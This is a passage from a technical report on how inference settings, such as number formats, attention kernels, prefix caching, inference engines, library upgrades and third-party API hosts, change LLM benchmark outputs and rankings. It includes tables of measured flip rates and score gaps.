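Most outputs that changed between bf16 and fp16 still received the same verdict. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats for only 26 percent of problems, but the pass or fail result was the same for 98 percent. The same model's verdicts were less stable on 100 GSM8K questions. It got nine right only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so 19 percent of verdicts changed while accuracy went from 27 to 28 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 66 percent,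 only 2 percent of verdicts changed. Verdicts may be more stable when a model is better at the task, but the Llama run used the model's own chat template and the Qwen run used none, so the difference could also come from prompt format.

### Attention kernels

Attention computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the tokens' query, key and value vectors and *d* is the length of a key. A textbook implementation calculates the whole table of scores *QK*ᵀ/√*d*, rounds it to the working format, applies the softmax, rounds again and multiplies by *V*. A fused kernel does all of this in one pass and keeps the intermediate values in fp32.

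Wu and Xu's comparison of the two (see "Why the same model can give different numbers") was one of several tests in which they changed a single factor and recorded the first answer token:

| What changed | Average of the largest logit difference | First token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Format, from fp32 to fp16 | 0.033 | 0.6% |
| Format, from fp32 to bf16 | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| Batch size from 1 to 50, in bf16 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
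| Textbook to fused attention, in fp32 | 0.00006 | 0% |
| Textbook to fused attention, in bf16 | 2.08 | 8.0% |

The two extra roundings in bf16 had a larger effect than any other change in the table, and they made the result less accurate. In bf16, the first token differed from the fp32 run on 7.4 percent of prompts with textbook attention and 1.8 percent with fused attention. An evaluator who switches to textbook attention, perhaps to inspect attention weights, should therefore not combine its bf16 scores with scores from a fused kernel.

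Two fused kernels can also produce different outputs. Verma switched vLLM from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, another library of attention kernels, and compared the greedy answers to 256 GSM8K questions. The switch changed the text of 52 to 55 percent of answers for Qwen3-8B, 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 43 percent for Mistral-7B. Reruns of Qwen3-8B changed under 1 percent, but the other two models had no rerun control.

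Verma's first accuracy figures for this switch were misleading because a limit of 256 tokens cut many answers short. Qwen3-8B scored 53.1 percent with one library and 54.7 percent with the other. With a limit of 512 tokens, the scores rose to 90.2 and 92.6 percent, while the share of changed texts stayed about the same. At this higher limit, the model answered six more questions correctly with FlashInfer. By McNemar's test, a net gain of six is significant at the 5 percent level only if no question went the other way (p = 0.03); seven gains and one loss give p = 0.07. The switch clearly changes the text, but Verma doesn't report the gains and losses separately, so we can't yet say that either library gives better answers.

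### Prefix caching

Many benchmark prompts begin with the same instructions and worked examples. Prefix caching stores the keys and values for that shared opening and reuses them for later prompts. In Verma's tests, this made processing 1 to 8.3 times as fast, depending on how much of the prompts could be reused.

In exact arithmetic, caching doesn't change a model's output. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that the keys and values for the opening of a text don't depend on what follows it, because attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

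On a GPU, however, the rounding can depend on how many tokens a kernel processes together. If the first 1,000 tokens of a 1,200-token prompt are already cached, the matrix multiplications have 200 rows instead of 1,200. The kernels may then add numbers in a different order, as they may when the batch size changes, so the keys and values for the last 200 tokens can differ slightly. The cached keys and values for the first 1,000 tokens may also differ if the software computed them during an earlier request with a different shape. The order of the questions can also affect the results, because the first prompt with a given opening has to run without the cache.

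Verma measured the effect on verdicts with five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions, each run with the cache off and on. These are the averages over the five sets:

| Model | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

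Even the largest change in accuracy is compatible with chance. Over the 1,000 questions, Llama gained about 29 correct answers and lost about 20, and a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The test did not compare verdicts between two runs with the cache off, so some of the 2 to 5 percent that flipped might have flipped without caching. Caching is therefore safe for an average score on a test like this one, but not for a claim about a particular question. Caching matters more for agents because they resend a growing history at every step (see "Judging dangerous-capability and safety results").

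In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared fp16 generation with and without the ordinary key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while a model writes a single answer. With the cache, the software computes keys and values only for the newest token at each step, instead of recomputing them for the whole text. They report that all 31,500 pairs of answers differed, while a smaller test in fp32 produced no flips.

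The fp32 result fits the usual account of rounding, but the fp16 effect is far larger than rounding errors normally cause. On average, the tokens that one run favoured were more than 20,000 times less probable in the other, and in some layers the activations were almost unrelated. In the paper's shorter fp16 test, the distance between the two distributions was about a hundred times smaller and the flip rate was around 1 percent. The models also answered fewer than 7 percent of the questions correctly, partly because a limit of 128 tokens cut answers off. The large differences may come from comparing texts that had already diverged, or from two programs that didn't compute the same thing, so the 100 percent figure is weak evidence about rounding.

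### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores every expert for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process that token. Suppose a layer uses two experts and the top three scores are 0.400, 0.251 and 0.250. If rounding reverses the order of the last two, a different pair of experts processes the token and the layer's output may change abruptly, much as a top-*k* autoencoder can switch features. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) warns that expert selection near such a tie can differ between runs or machines, and avoids the problem by doing the whole calculation in integers.

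The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it makes benchmark results less stable. *Variational Routing* (2026) added small artificial noise to the router's input in a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the selected experts changed, especially in certain groups of layers. This shows that routers can be sensitive to small noise, but not that ordinary changes in batch size produce enough noise to have this effect.

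Verma tested batch size by running one fixed prompt alone, in batches of identical prompts and in a mixed batch. In the first test, Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without separate experts), gave two distinct answers across the five conditions, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave four. This clear contrast did not repeat in five further rounds. In those rounds, Qwen3-8B gave one distinct answer, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two, and Qwen3-14B, another dense model, also gave two. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture of experts, averaged 3.8.

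These models differ in size, training and code as well as architecture, and Verma never recorded which experts they selected, so the test can't show that routing caused the extra answers. Du and colleagues also found that a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, gave identical output on reruns within one format, so routing doesn't by itself make a run random. A better test would log the selected experts at two batch sizes and check whether the first change of expert comes before the first change of token. Without such a test, evaluators have good reason to run a mixture-of-experts model at more than one batch size, but not to assume that it is less stable than a dense one.

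### When the noise averages out and when it reorders models

These results may mean that flips cancel out and leave scores intact. *Dating the Model* (2026) supports this reading with tests of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with more than 15,000 questions. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.61 percent of the mean across batch sizes from 1 to 128, 0.52 percent across the three number formats and 0.48 percent across three GPU types. For a mean score of 65 percent, 0.61 percent is about 0.4 percentage points. Shuffling the answer options and changing the date in the prompt each had a larger effect.

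The noise may matter most when people rank models with similar scores, which is the most common use of benchmarks. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) argues that the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard depends on the questions whose verdicts change most easily. On the full benchmark, four different models ranked first depending on the evaluation settings. On random subsets of 100 questions, an average of 5.1 different models did. These settings are choices in the evaluation code, not rounding, so the paper shows that close rankings are fragile but not that rounding alone overturns them.

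Both readings can be right, because the size of the effect depends on the number of questions. Suppose a share *f* of verdicts flips between two settings, and that flips are independent and equally likely to be gains or losses. The change in a model's score then has a standard deviation of √(*f*/*N*) for *N* questions. Verma's caching results, with 200 questions per set, provide a rough check. The formula predicts standard deviations of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0 points for the three models from their observed flip rates. The actual values were 0.7, 1.4 and 0.6, so the formula is about right but slightly overestimates the variation.

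For the gap between two models with flip rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the standard deviation is √((*f*₁ + *f*₂)/*N*):

| Questions | If 3% of each model's verdicts flip | If 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 200 | 1.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 15,000 (about the size of MMLU) | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

A two-point lead on GSM8K is therefore safe from noise at the 3 percent flip rate, but even a ten-point lead on a 30-question test may not be. Averaging over more questions also doesn't remove the error if most flips go in the same direction. When bf16 is too coarse to distinguish a model's logits, as with Pythia-70M, a larger test measures the resulting error more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

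Yuan and colleagues' results on AIME show how repeated sampling can stabilise a ranking. They sampled 16 answers per problem from both reasoning models at a temperature of 0.7, using three number formats and six A100 settings. The Qwen model's average was always at least 52.7 percent and the Llama model's was at most 46.5 percent, so the Qwen model ranked higher in every combination. By contrast, the Qwen model's score ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent in single greedy runs in bf16.

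They recommend this kind of averaging when an evaluator has enough compute, and fp32 for a single greedy run (see "Running a model deterministically" for their less resource-intensive alternative). They also argue that low precision adds variance to sampled scores, but their results don't clearly show this. The Qwen model's average in bf16 had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 with 64, while sampling alone could produce standard deviations of up to 2.3 and 1.1. With 64 answers, fp32 also varied more than bf16. On a test like AIME, noise from rounding is hard to tell apart from the sampling noise that an evaluator should report anyway, because once rounding has changed one token, the rest of a sampled answer is in effect a new draw.

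A repeatable score can still be unrepresentative. In fp32, greedy decoding gave the Qwen model the same score, 43.3 percent, on all six A100 settings, about 11 points below its average with sampling. Greedy decoding may suit this model badly, but a reader who saw the same score six times could mistake it for a precise measurement of ability.

Reporting only the best of several scores can exaggerate a model's ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyses this effect, the winner's curse, on leaderboards, where the top entry probably had good luck as well as ability. The same applies to the best score from one model run under several settings. The Qwen model's six greedy bf16 scores average 45.6 percent, and a developer who published only the best would report a score almost eight points higher.

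Before claiming that one model beats another, an evaluator can run both at two batch sizes, count each model's flipped verdicts and put the two flip rates into the formula. If the lead is less than about twice the result, the ranking could change with the server's load. A larger lead still has to pass the paired significance test, because the formula covers only noise from the software, not from the choice of questions.

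## Changing the inference engine or upgrading a library

Switching inference engines changes the kernels, and therefore the rounding. It can also change the input tokens and the rule for choosing the next token, and these changes cause the largest differences in score. Upgrading a library can have the same effects.

### Five engines and a reference

Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with Hugging Face transformers, which served as the reference. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 GPU, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points. (SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions.)

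| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B (reasoning) | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The median gap is 3.3 points. Both gaps above 10 points come from Ollama's low scores on GSM8K. The DeepSeek model scored 78.47 percent with transformers and 61.87 percent with Ollama, a net loss of 219 correct answers, but its answers differed between the two on 361 of the 1,319 questions (27.37 percent).

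The models ranked in the same order as on transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, because most of their scores were far apart. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by one question, although it trailed by five on transformers.

No engine consistently gave the best scores. Transformers had the best average rank, but excluding either GSM8K or Qwen3 Thinking 30B puts vLLM first. Evaluators still have a strong reason to use a faster engine, since on Qwen3 30B, transformers generated 12 tokens per second and SGLang generated 137.

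### What caused the gaps

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature of an engine at a time and repeated two of the benchmarks. The table shows how many points each change added to the score, or the range where several engines have the feature.

| Change | Engine | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GPQA | DeepSeek, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | Ollama | +8.3 | +7.4 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
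| Remove the extra start token | LMDeploy | not applicable | +4.7 | not applicable | 0 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | +1.7 | +11.7 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Turn off prefix caching | Four engines | −1.1 to +0.5 | −0.5 to +0.5 | −0.5 to +1.0 | −0.5 to +3.5 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.2 | 0 to +0.2 | −0.5 to +1.5 | −1.5 to 0 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | −3.5 |

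A start token marks the beginning of a text. The chat templates for Llama and the DeepSeek model already include one, but Ollama added a second, even when set to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy also added a second one for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no start token.

A repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. In the usual formula, a penalty θ changes a logit *z* as follows:

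*z′* = *z*/θ if *z* is positive, and *z′* = θ*z* otherwise

Ollama's default for θ was 1.1, which lowers a repeated token's logit from 20 to 18.2, below a new token's logit of 19. A worked math solution has to repeat numbers from the question, which probably explains why the penalty lowered GSM8K scores so much.

The other three features change only the rounding or the handling of exact ties. CUDA graphs are sequences of GPU operations that an engine records and replays to save time. The engine may use different kernels when it replays them, though replaying does not itself alter the arithmetic. When two logits are exactly equal, PyTorch selects the token with the lower vocabulary number, while LMDeploy's parallel kernel selects one arbitrarily. When LMDeploy was given PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model answered seven fewer GPQA questions correctly, but little changed elsewhere. None of these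 features consistently raised or lowered scores. Pape and colleagues also compared activations after every layer and found that small differences built up across layers, with no single faulty layer.

On GSM8K, the differences between implementations almost disappear once the defaults match. With LMDeploy's extra start token removed, the DeepSeek model scores between 78.24 and 78.47 percent on every implementation except Ollama, a range of three questions. The result for Ollama is less certain because Pape and colleagues tested its two corrections only separately. Adding the two gains would bring Llama to 84.3 percent, close to its transformers score of 84.2 percent. For the DeepSeek model, the sum would be 80.9 percent, above the reference score, so the two gains probably overlap.

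Gaps of several points remain on the smaller benchmarks. Qwen3 4B is the clearest example, because its template has no start token and the penalty did not change its accuracy on either benchmark. Its scores still ranged over 4.1 points on GPQA, or about eight questions. A gap this large can occur even if no engine is better than the others. If one verdict in ten flips at random between any two engines, six scores on 198 questions will typically span about four points.

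The large gaps persisted on another type of GPU and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Changing the engine also changed the success rate of jailbreak prompts against the DeepSeek model by 8.9 points (see "Judging dangerous-capability and safety results").

### Factual and bias benchmarks

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, tested three smaller models on four factual benchmarks and two of social bias. Besides vLLM and Ollama, they included two layers of software that sit on top of transformers: its own "pipeline" interface and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications. With greedy decoding, the scores differed from those of plain transformers by these averages, in percentage points:

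| Software | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LangChain | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| vLLM | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ollama | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

LangChain and plain transformers ran the same copy of each model, so neither weights nor kernels can explain the 4.9-point difference for Llama. Masoudian and colleagues attribute it to the way LangChain builds the prompt.

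The study attributes vLLM's 2.5-point difference on Qwen to rounding in its kernels, but the defaults it lists suggest another cause. Qwen's configuration file sets a repetition penalty of 1.1, which transformers applies and vLLM did not. The reported greedy settings fix the temperature, the seed and the answer length, but not the penalty. The other two models have no such penalty in transformers, and their scores were nearly the same in both engines. In a separate test with sampling, the study set the penalty to 1.1 in all the software, and Qwen's average difference across the software on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points. A greedy run with the penalty off in both engines would show whether it caused the 2.5-point difference.

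The paper concludes that factual benchmarks are more sensitive to the software than bias benchmarks. That depends on the settings:

| Model | Greedy, factual | Greedy, bias | Defaults, factual | Defaults, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.7 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.4 |

With greedy decoding, two of the three models' scores changed more on bias than on the factual benchmarks. Factual scores changed more for all three models only when each program used its own defaults, and much of that change came from answer length. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. When every program had a limit of 256 tokens and kept its other defaults, the difference in factual scores between programs fell to 0.4 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Qwen, but rose to 9.5 for Llama.

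In a test by Verma, Qwen3-8B scored only 1.4 percent on GSM8K when its output was limited to 16 tokens, which is vLLM's default. An evaluator who leaves that default in place could get a low score almost entirely because the answers were cut off.

### Upgrades that changed outputs

Some upgrades change how the software samples. Early in 2025, vLLM applied the sampling settings recommended by a model's developers only if the user asked for them, as vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling* explains. Version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, began applying them by default, which its release notes list as a breaking change. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images, the recommended settings keep only the most likely token, so users of the upgraded server in effect got greedy decoding at any temperature. The new default applied to the server but not to offline scripts, so two people using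 the same version could sample differently.

At about the same time, vLLM moved to a rewritten engine called V1, which turned prefix caching on by default (Red Hat, 2025). V1 also changed what vLLM's reported log-probabilities mean. According to vLLM's V1 guide, they now describe the model's raw output, before temperature or penalties are applied. Suppose two tokens are the only candidates and their logits differ by 1. The more likely token has a raw log-probability of −0.31, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes it to −0.13. A study comparing log-probabilities across the two engines at that temperature would find a difference even if every logit were identical.

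Pardinas and Kamalloo encountered several of these changes at once when they upgraded from vLLM 0.8.5 to 0.18.1 (*vLLM V0 to V1*, Hugging Face, 2026). They were using vLLM to generate text for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored outputs. After the upgrade, the reward curve diverged from the old one. Requesting processed log-probabilities removed a constant offset but not the rest of the gap. To match the old run, they also had to turn off prefix caching and a new scheduling method, restore the old way of loading updated weights, and compute the final logits in fp32. In a separate test, batch-invariant kernels did not close the gap.

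Upgrading transformers can change the number format in which an unmodified script loads a model's weights. According to Hugging Face's documentation, version 4 loads weights in fp32 by default, whatever format they are stored in. The release notes for a test version of transformers 5 list a new default, "auto", which takes the format from the model's own files. After the upgrade, a script that doesn't specify a format therefore loads a bf16 model in bf16 instead of fp32.

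Explicitly requesting a format did not always work either. Hugging Face's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints*, a fix from about June 2026, describes a bug that silently ignored the request for some multimodal models, including Qwen3.5. A researcher who asked for an fp32 reference could have received the stored format instead. Reading the format from the loaded weights is safer than relying on the request.

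Tokenizers, which turn text into token IDs, change too. In late 2025, transformers 4.57.2 fixed a problem with some Mistral tokenizers, but Hugging Face withdrew the release because of another bug. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes how version 5 redesigned the tokenizer code. The final version came out in January 2026, and since then Hugging Face (2026) has planned minor releases every week instead of every five weeks. Two researchers who install the latest version a month apart may therefore get versions that differ by several releases.

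Even the result of a plain matrix multiplication can change when a lower-level library is upgraded. The Nvidia forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* describes a case from after CUDA 9.1's release in December 2017. It quotes Nvidia's documentation, which says that its matrix library gives bit-for-bit identical results within one toolkit version on matching GPUs, but that results may change between versions. vLLM's *Reproducibility* likewise says results are repeatable only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

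The effect of a new PyTorch version alone is harder to document because it usually arrives with other changes. For example, vLLM 0.10.2, released in September 2025, combined a move to PyTorch 2.8.0 with 740 code changes. Some changes also correct earlier errors, so the new score may be the right one. vLLM 0.11.1, from late 2025, fixed several faults in the scheduling method that Pardinas and Kamalloo later turned off.

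The evaluation harness, the program that builds the prompts and scores the answers, also has versions. Masoudian and colleagues cite 2024 work by Biderman and others, which found that new versions of the widely used LM Evaluation Harness shifted the scores of unchanged models. Such shifts could be large. Verma reports that three rules for finding the final number in the same saved GSM8K answers gave accuracies of 54.6, 87.9 and 90.4 percent.

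### How developers accept a new kernel

Many upgrades replace a kernel with a faster one. Requiring identical output would rule out any kernel that adds numbers in a different order, so developers usually accept a replacement if its results stay within a tolerance. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, examined the standard test, which compares the new output *y*new with the reference *y*ref on a set of test inputs. Every element must satisfy

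|*y*new − *y*ref| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*new|

KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU kernels, sets both *a* and *r* to 0.0001 in fp32 and 0.01 in fp16 and bf16. An output of 20 in bf16 can therefore be off by 0.21 and still pass. If that output is a logit, an error of that size is enough to reverse many near-ties. KernelBench's developers chose these values from experience, with little evidence about their effect on whole models.

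Wang and colleagues took 1,160 published kernels that had passed the test and put them into 13 models that handle text, images or speech. They made 2,739 comparisons, each with the kernel for one operation replaced. At least one final output changed in 55 percent of the comparisons, though the median share of outputs that changed was only 0.07 percent. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point in 94.7 percent of the comparisons. Most larger shifts were losses, and in 11 comparisons accuracy fell by more than 50 points. In the worst case, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0 to 5.5 percent.

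Losses of that size look more like the result of broken kernels than of rounding. In fp16, two of three replacements for the same model's final multiplication lowered its MMLU result by 59.5 points, because 840 of 1,000 questions produced infinite or undefined scores. The third replacement changed no answers. All three had passed the test, which is possible because it uses its own inputs instead of the model's activations.

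A single tolerance also suits some operations much better than others. Wang and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.01 to one operation at a time in Gemma-4-12B, running in fp16. Errors in a normalisation step after attention changed 73.6 percent of the MMLU answers, while errors in the final logits changed none. Later layers can amplify an early error, but an error of up to 0.01 in the final logits can reorder only options whose logits are less than 0.02 apart. Wang and colleagues do not give a tolerance that would be safe everywhere. They also tested kernels from a public leaderboard and an automated optimiser, so the failure rate they found may not apply to the kernels in established libraries.

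### Finding out why a score moved

Suppose a model scored 84 percent before an upgrade and 76 percent after it. The evaluator should first restore the old environment and confirm that it still gives about 84 percent. The next step is to score the old saved answers with the new harness, which takes minutes and needs no GPU. If this alone gives 76 percent, the drop comes from a change in scoring rather than in the model's answers.

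Next, for a few dozen prompts, the evaluator should compare the token IDs that reach the model in each version, not just the prompt text. They should fix any mismatch before the later checks, since different inputs will make the outputs differ throughout.

The next thing to check is the **decoding settings** the engine used, including those the script doesn't set: temperature, top-k and top-p (which limit the candidates for sampling), repetition penalty, stop conditions and maximum length. Setting each one explicitly protects against later changes to the defaults. It also helps to compare the share of answers that reached the length limit before and after the change. If it rose from 1 to 30 percent, truncation may explain a lower score.

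**If the input and settings match, the evaluator can compare logits on a fixed prefix.** Both versions should process the same finished text, such as a prompt with its old answer, and return the log-probability of each token. Prefix caching should be off, the batch size should be one, and both versions should return the same kind of log-probability.

Some published figures help in judging the result. In the forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user found log-probability gaps of about 0.002 between vLLM and transformers, which almost disappeared in fp32. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide for its reinforcement-learning software, converts each gap to a ratio of probabilities, averages the ratios and recommends investigating if the average exceeds 1.05. A gap of 0.002 corresponds to a ratio of 1.002. The largest single gap is also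 worth checking.

An upgrade that changes many confident answers has probably done more than alter the rounding. In the comparisons where Wang and colleagues saw at most 1 percent of outputs change, 95.5 percent of the changes were on inputs where the two leading options were less than 5 percentage points apart. In the comparisons where more than 10 percent changed, most of the confident answers changed too.

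**The last and slowest step is to compare activations layer by layer on the same prefix.** Before starting, the evaluator can turn off optional features such as CUDA graphs one at a time, in case one is causing the gap. A difference that grows gradually, as in the engines Pape and colleagues traced, points to rounding, while a sudden jump shows where to look for a bug. Wang and colleagues made the search more precise by running the old and new kernels on the same input at every call, so that errors from earlier layers could not hide the source. In an image model that had lost 52 points, the two kernels disagreed at 66 of 72 calls, although the first disagreement was smaller than 0.00001.

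Exact equality is too strict a standard for this comparison. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that making vLLM match the training library TorchTitan bit for bit required auditing every kernel call. If the remaining gap nearly disappears in fp32 and no layer shows an unusually large difference, the upgrade has changed only the rounding. The old and new scores still shouldn't appear on the same leaderboard, and any model in a close comparison needs to be rerun on the new version.

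## Evaluating a model served by someone else

Many evaluators use an API to send prompts to a model on another company's machines, and get back text and sometimes a few probabilities. They have no alternative with closed models, and the largest open models need a server with eight or more GPUs. The evaluator can't see the batch size, number format, kernels or cache state, and the company can change any of them during a benchmark.

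### Developers, hosts and routers

A developer that serves its own model controls both the weights and the software, so its API is the natural reference for how the model should behave. However, the API may restrict which settings an evaluator can use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* how it investigated odd benchmark scores that users had reported for its model Kimi K2 Thinking. It traced many of them to wrong decoding settings, and its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, which prevents evaluators from using greedy decoding.

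A third-party host downloads published weights and serves them with its own software. It may compress the weights, shorten the context or write faster kernels. All 51 managed platforms in Pape and colleagues' January 2026 survey were proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect their code. Popular models have many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025 and found that they differed in context length, supported protocols and error handling.

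A router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several hosts. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, routing made Qwen3-32B 37.8 percent cheaper than using the official service directly. But a router may send different questions from the same benchmark to different hosts, so the score mixes results from different set-ups. To avoid this, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) fixed the host for each run, turned off the router's fallbacks, and checked the host's tag on all 200 runs of its DeepSeek and Qwen models. It used two hosts per model and published the results for each.

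### A model replaced under its old name

On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Anyone who started a benchmark before the redirect and finished it afterward, using the same model name, would have averaged the scores of two different models.

Together AI listed the redirect in its public changelog, but the answers alone were enough to detect it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) had been monitoring 53 endpoints, each a single model at a single host. For each endpoint, they first looked for very short prompts that gave different first tokens across three requests at temperature zero. They call these prompts border inputs, meaning that the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. Even a small change to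 the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one of the tokens appears.

They sampled up to five border inputs per endpoint 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each every day for 23 days. To compare a day with the baseline, they used the total variation distance:

*TV* = ½ Σᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of answers that were token *i* in the baseline and on the day being tested. If a prompt goes from an even split between two tokens to always giving one of them, the distance is 0.5. Three answers to a single prompt are poor evidence of a change, because two equally likely tokens give three identical answers a quarter of the time. The team therefore averaged the distance over the prompts, and counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

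Eight endpoints count as changed under this rule. Only the Mistral redirect is directly confirmed. Two of the others served DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Another host, Together, had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, so Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made the same swap.

A redirect is fairly easy to catch because it affects every request, but faults that affect only some requests are harder. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If bad answers occur at random at that rate, there is a 59 percent chance that three test requests will return none. A benchmark average may not reveal the fault either. If accuracy on the affected requests falls from 80 to 40 percent, the overall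 score drops from 80 to 73.6 percent, and an unpaired comparison on 198 questions can't reliably distinguish that drop from chance.

UW SyFI's *Ekka* (2026) describes a University of Washington tool for diagnosing "silent errors", bugs that make serving software return well-formed but wrong answers without any error message. Some of these faults may appear only on a busy server. According to OpenClawEco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a second-hand account, users of Zhipu's GLM-5 reported garbled and repetitive output from coding agents, and the company said the problem arose under high load. Hosts can guard against some faults that customers cannot check for. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a safeguard that aborts a request if it would otherwise read the wrong page of cached data, with a slowdown of less than 1 percent.

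### How much hosts differ

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI services, began publishing an index of how much of an open model's accuracy each host preserves. The company runs a reference copy of the official weights with the developer's recommended settings and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the reference copy's. The index averages three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. A host counts as matching the reference copy if its 95 percent confidence interval includes 100 percent.

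For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts in autumn 2026, with results from 78 to 104 percent. The next table sets nine of them beside the company's August 2025 AIME scores, which Willison reproduced at the time:

| Host | AIME score, August 2025 | Share of reference accuracy, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 93.3% | 102% |
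| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 98% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 81% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 97% |

The columns come from different tests, so the difference between their scores isn't meaningful. Still, Amazon and Azure had the lowest AIME scores of these nine hosts in 2025 and were at or near the reference a year later, while Together went from joint first to last. (The 78 percent was Google Vertex's, which is not in the 2025 list.) An old comparison is therefore a poor guide to which host to use today. Amazon's 104 percent doesn't mean that it improved the model, since a few points either way can be noise.

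The known causes of the large gaps are mostly output limits and formatting, not rounding. Some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, against 37 percent for the reference, and Artificial Analysis attributes this to how hosts parse and format the calls. If one of these hosts matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and they scored no more than half as high as the reference on the academic questions. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro hosts matched the reference, so large losses are not inevitable.

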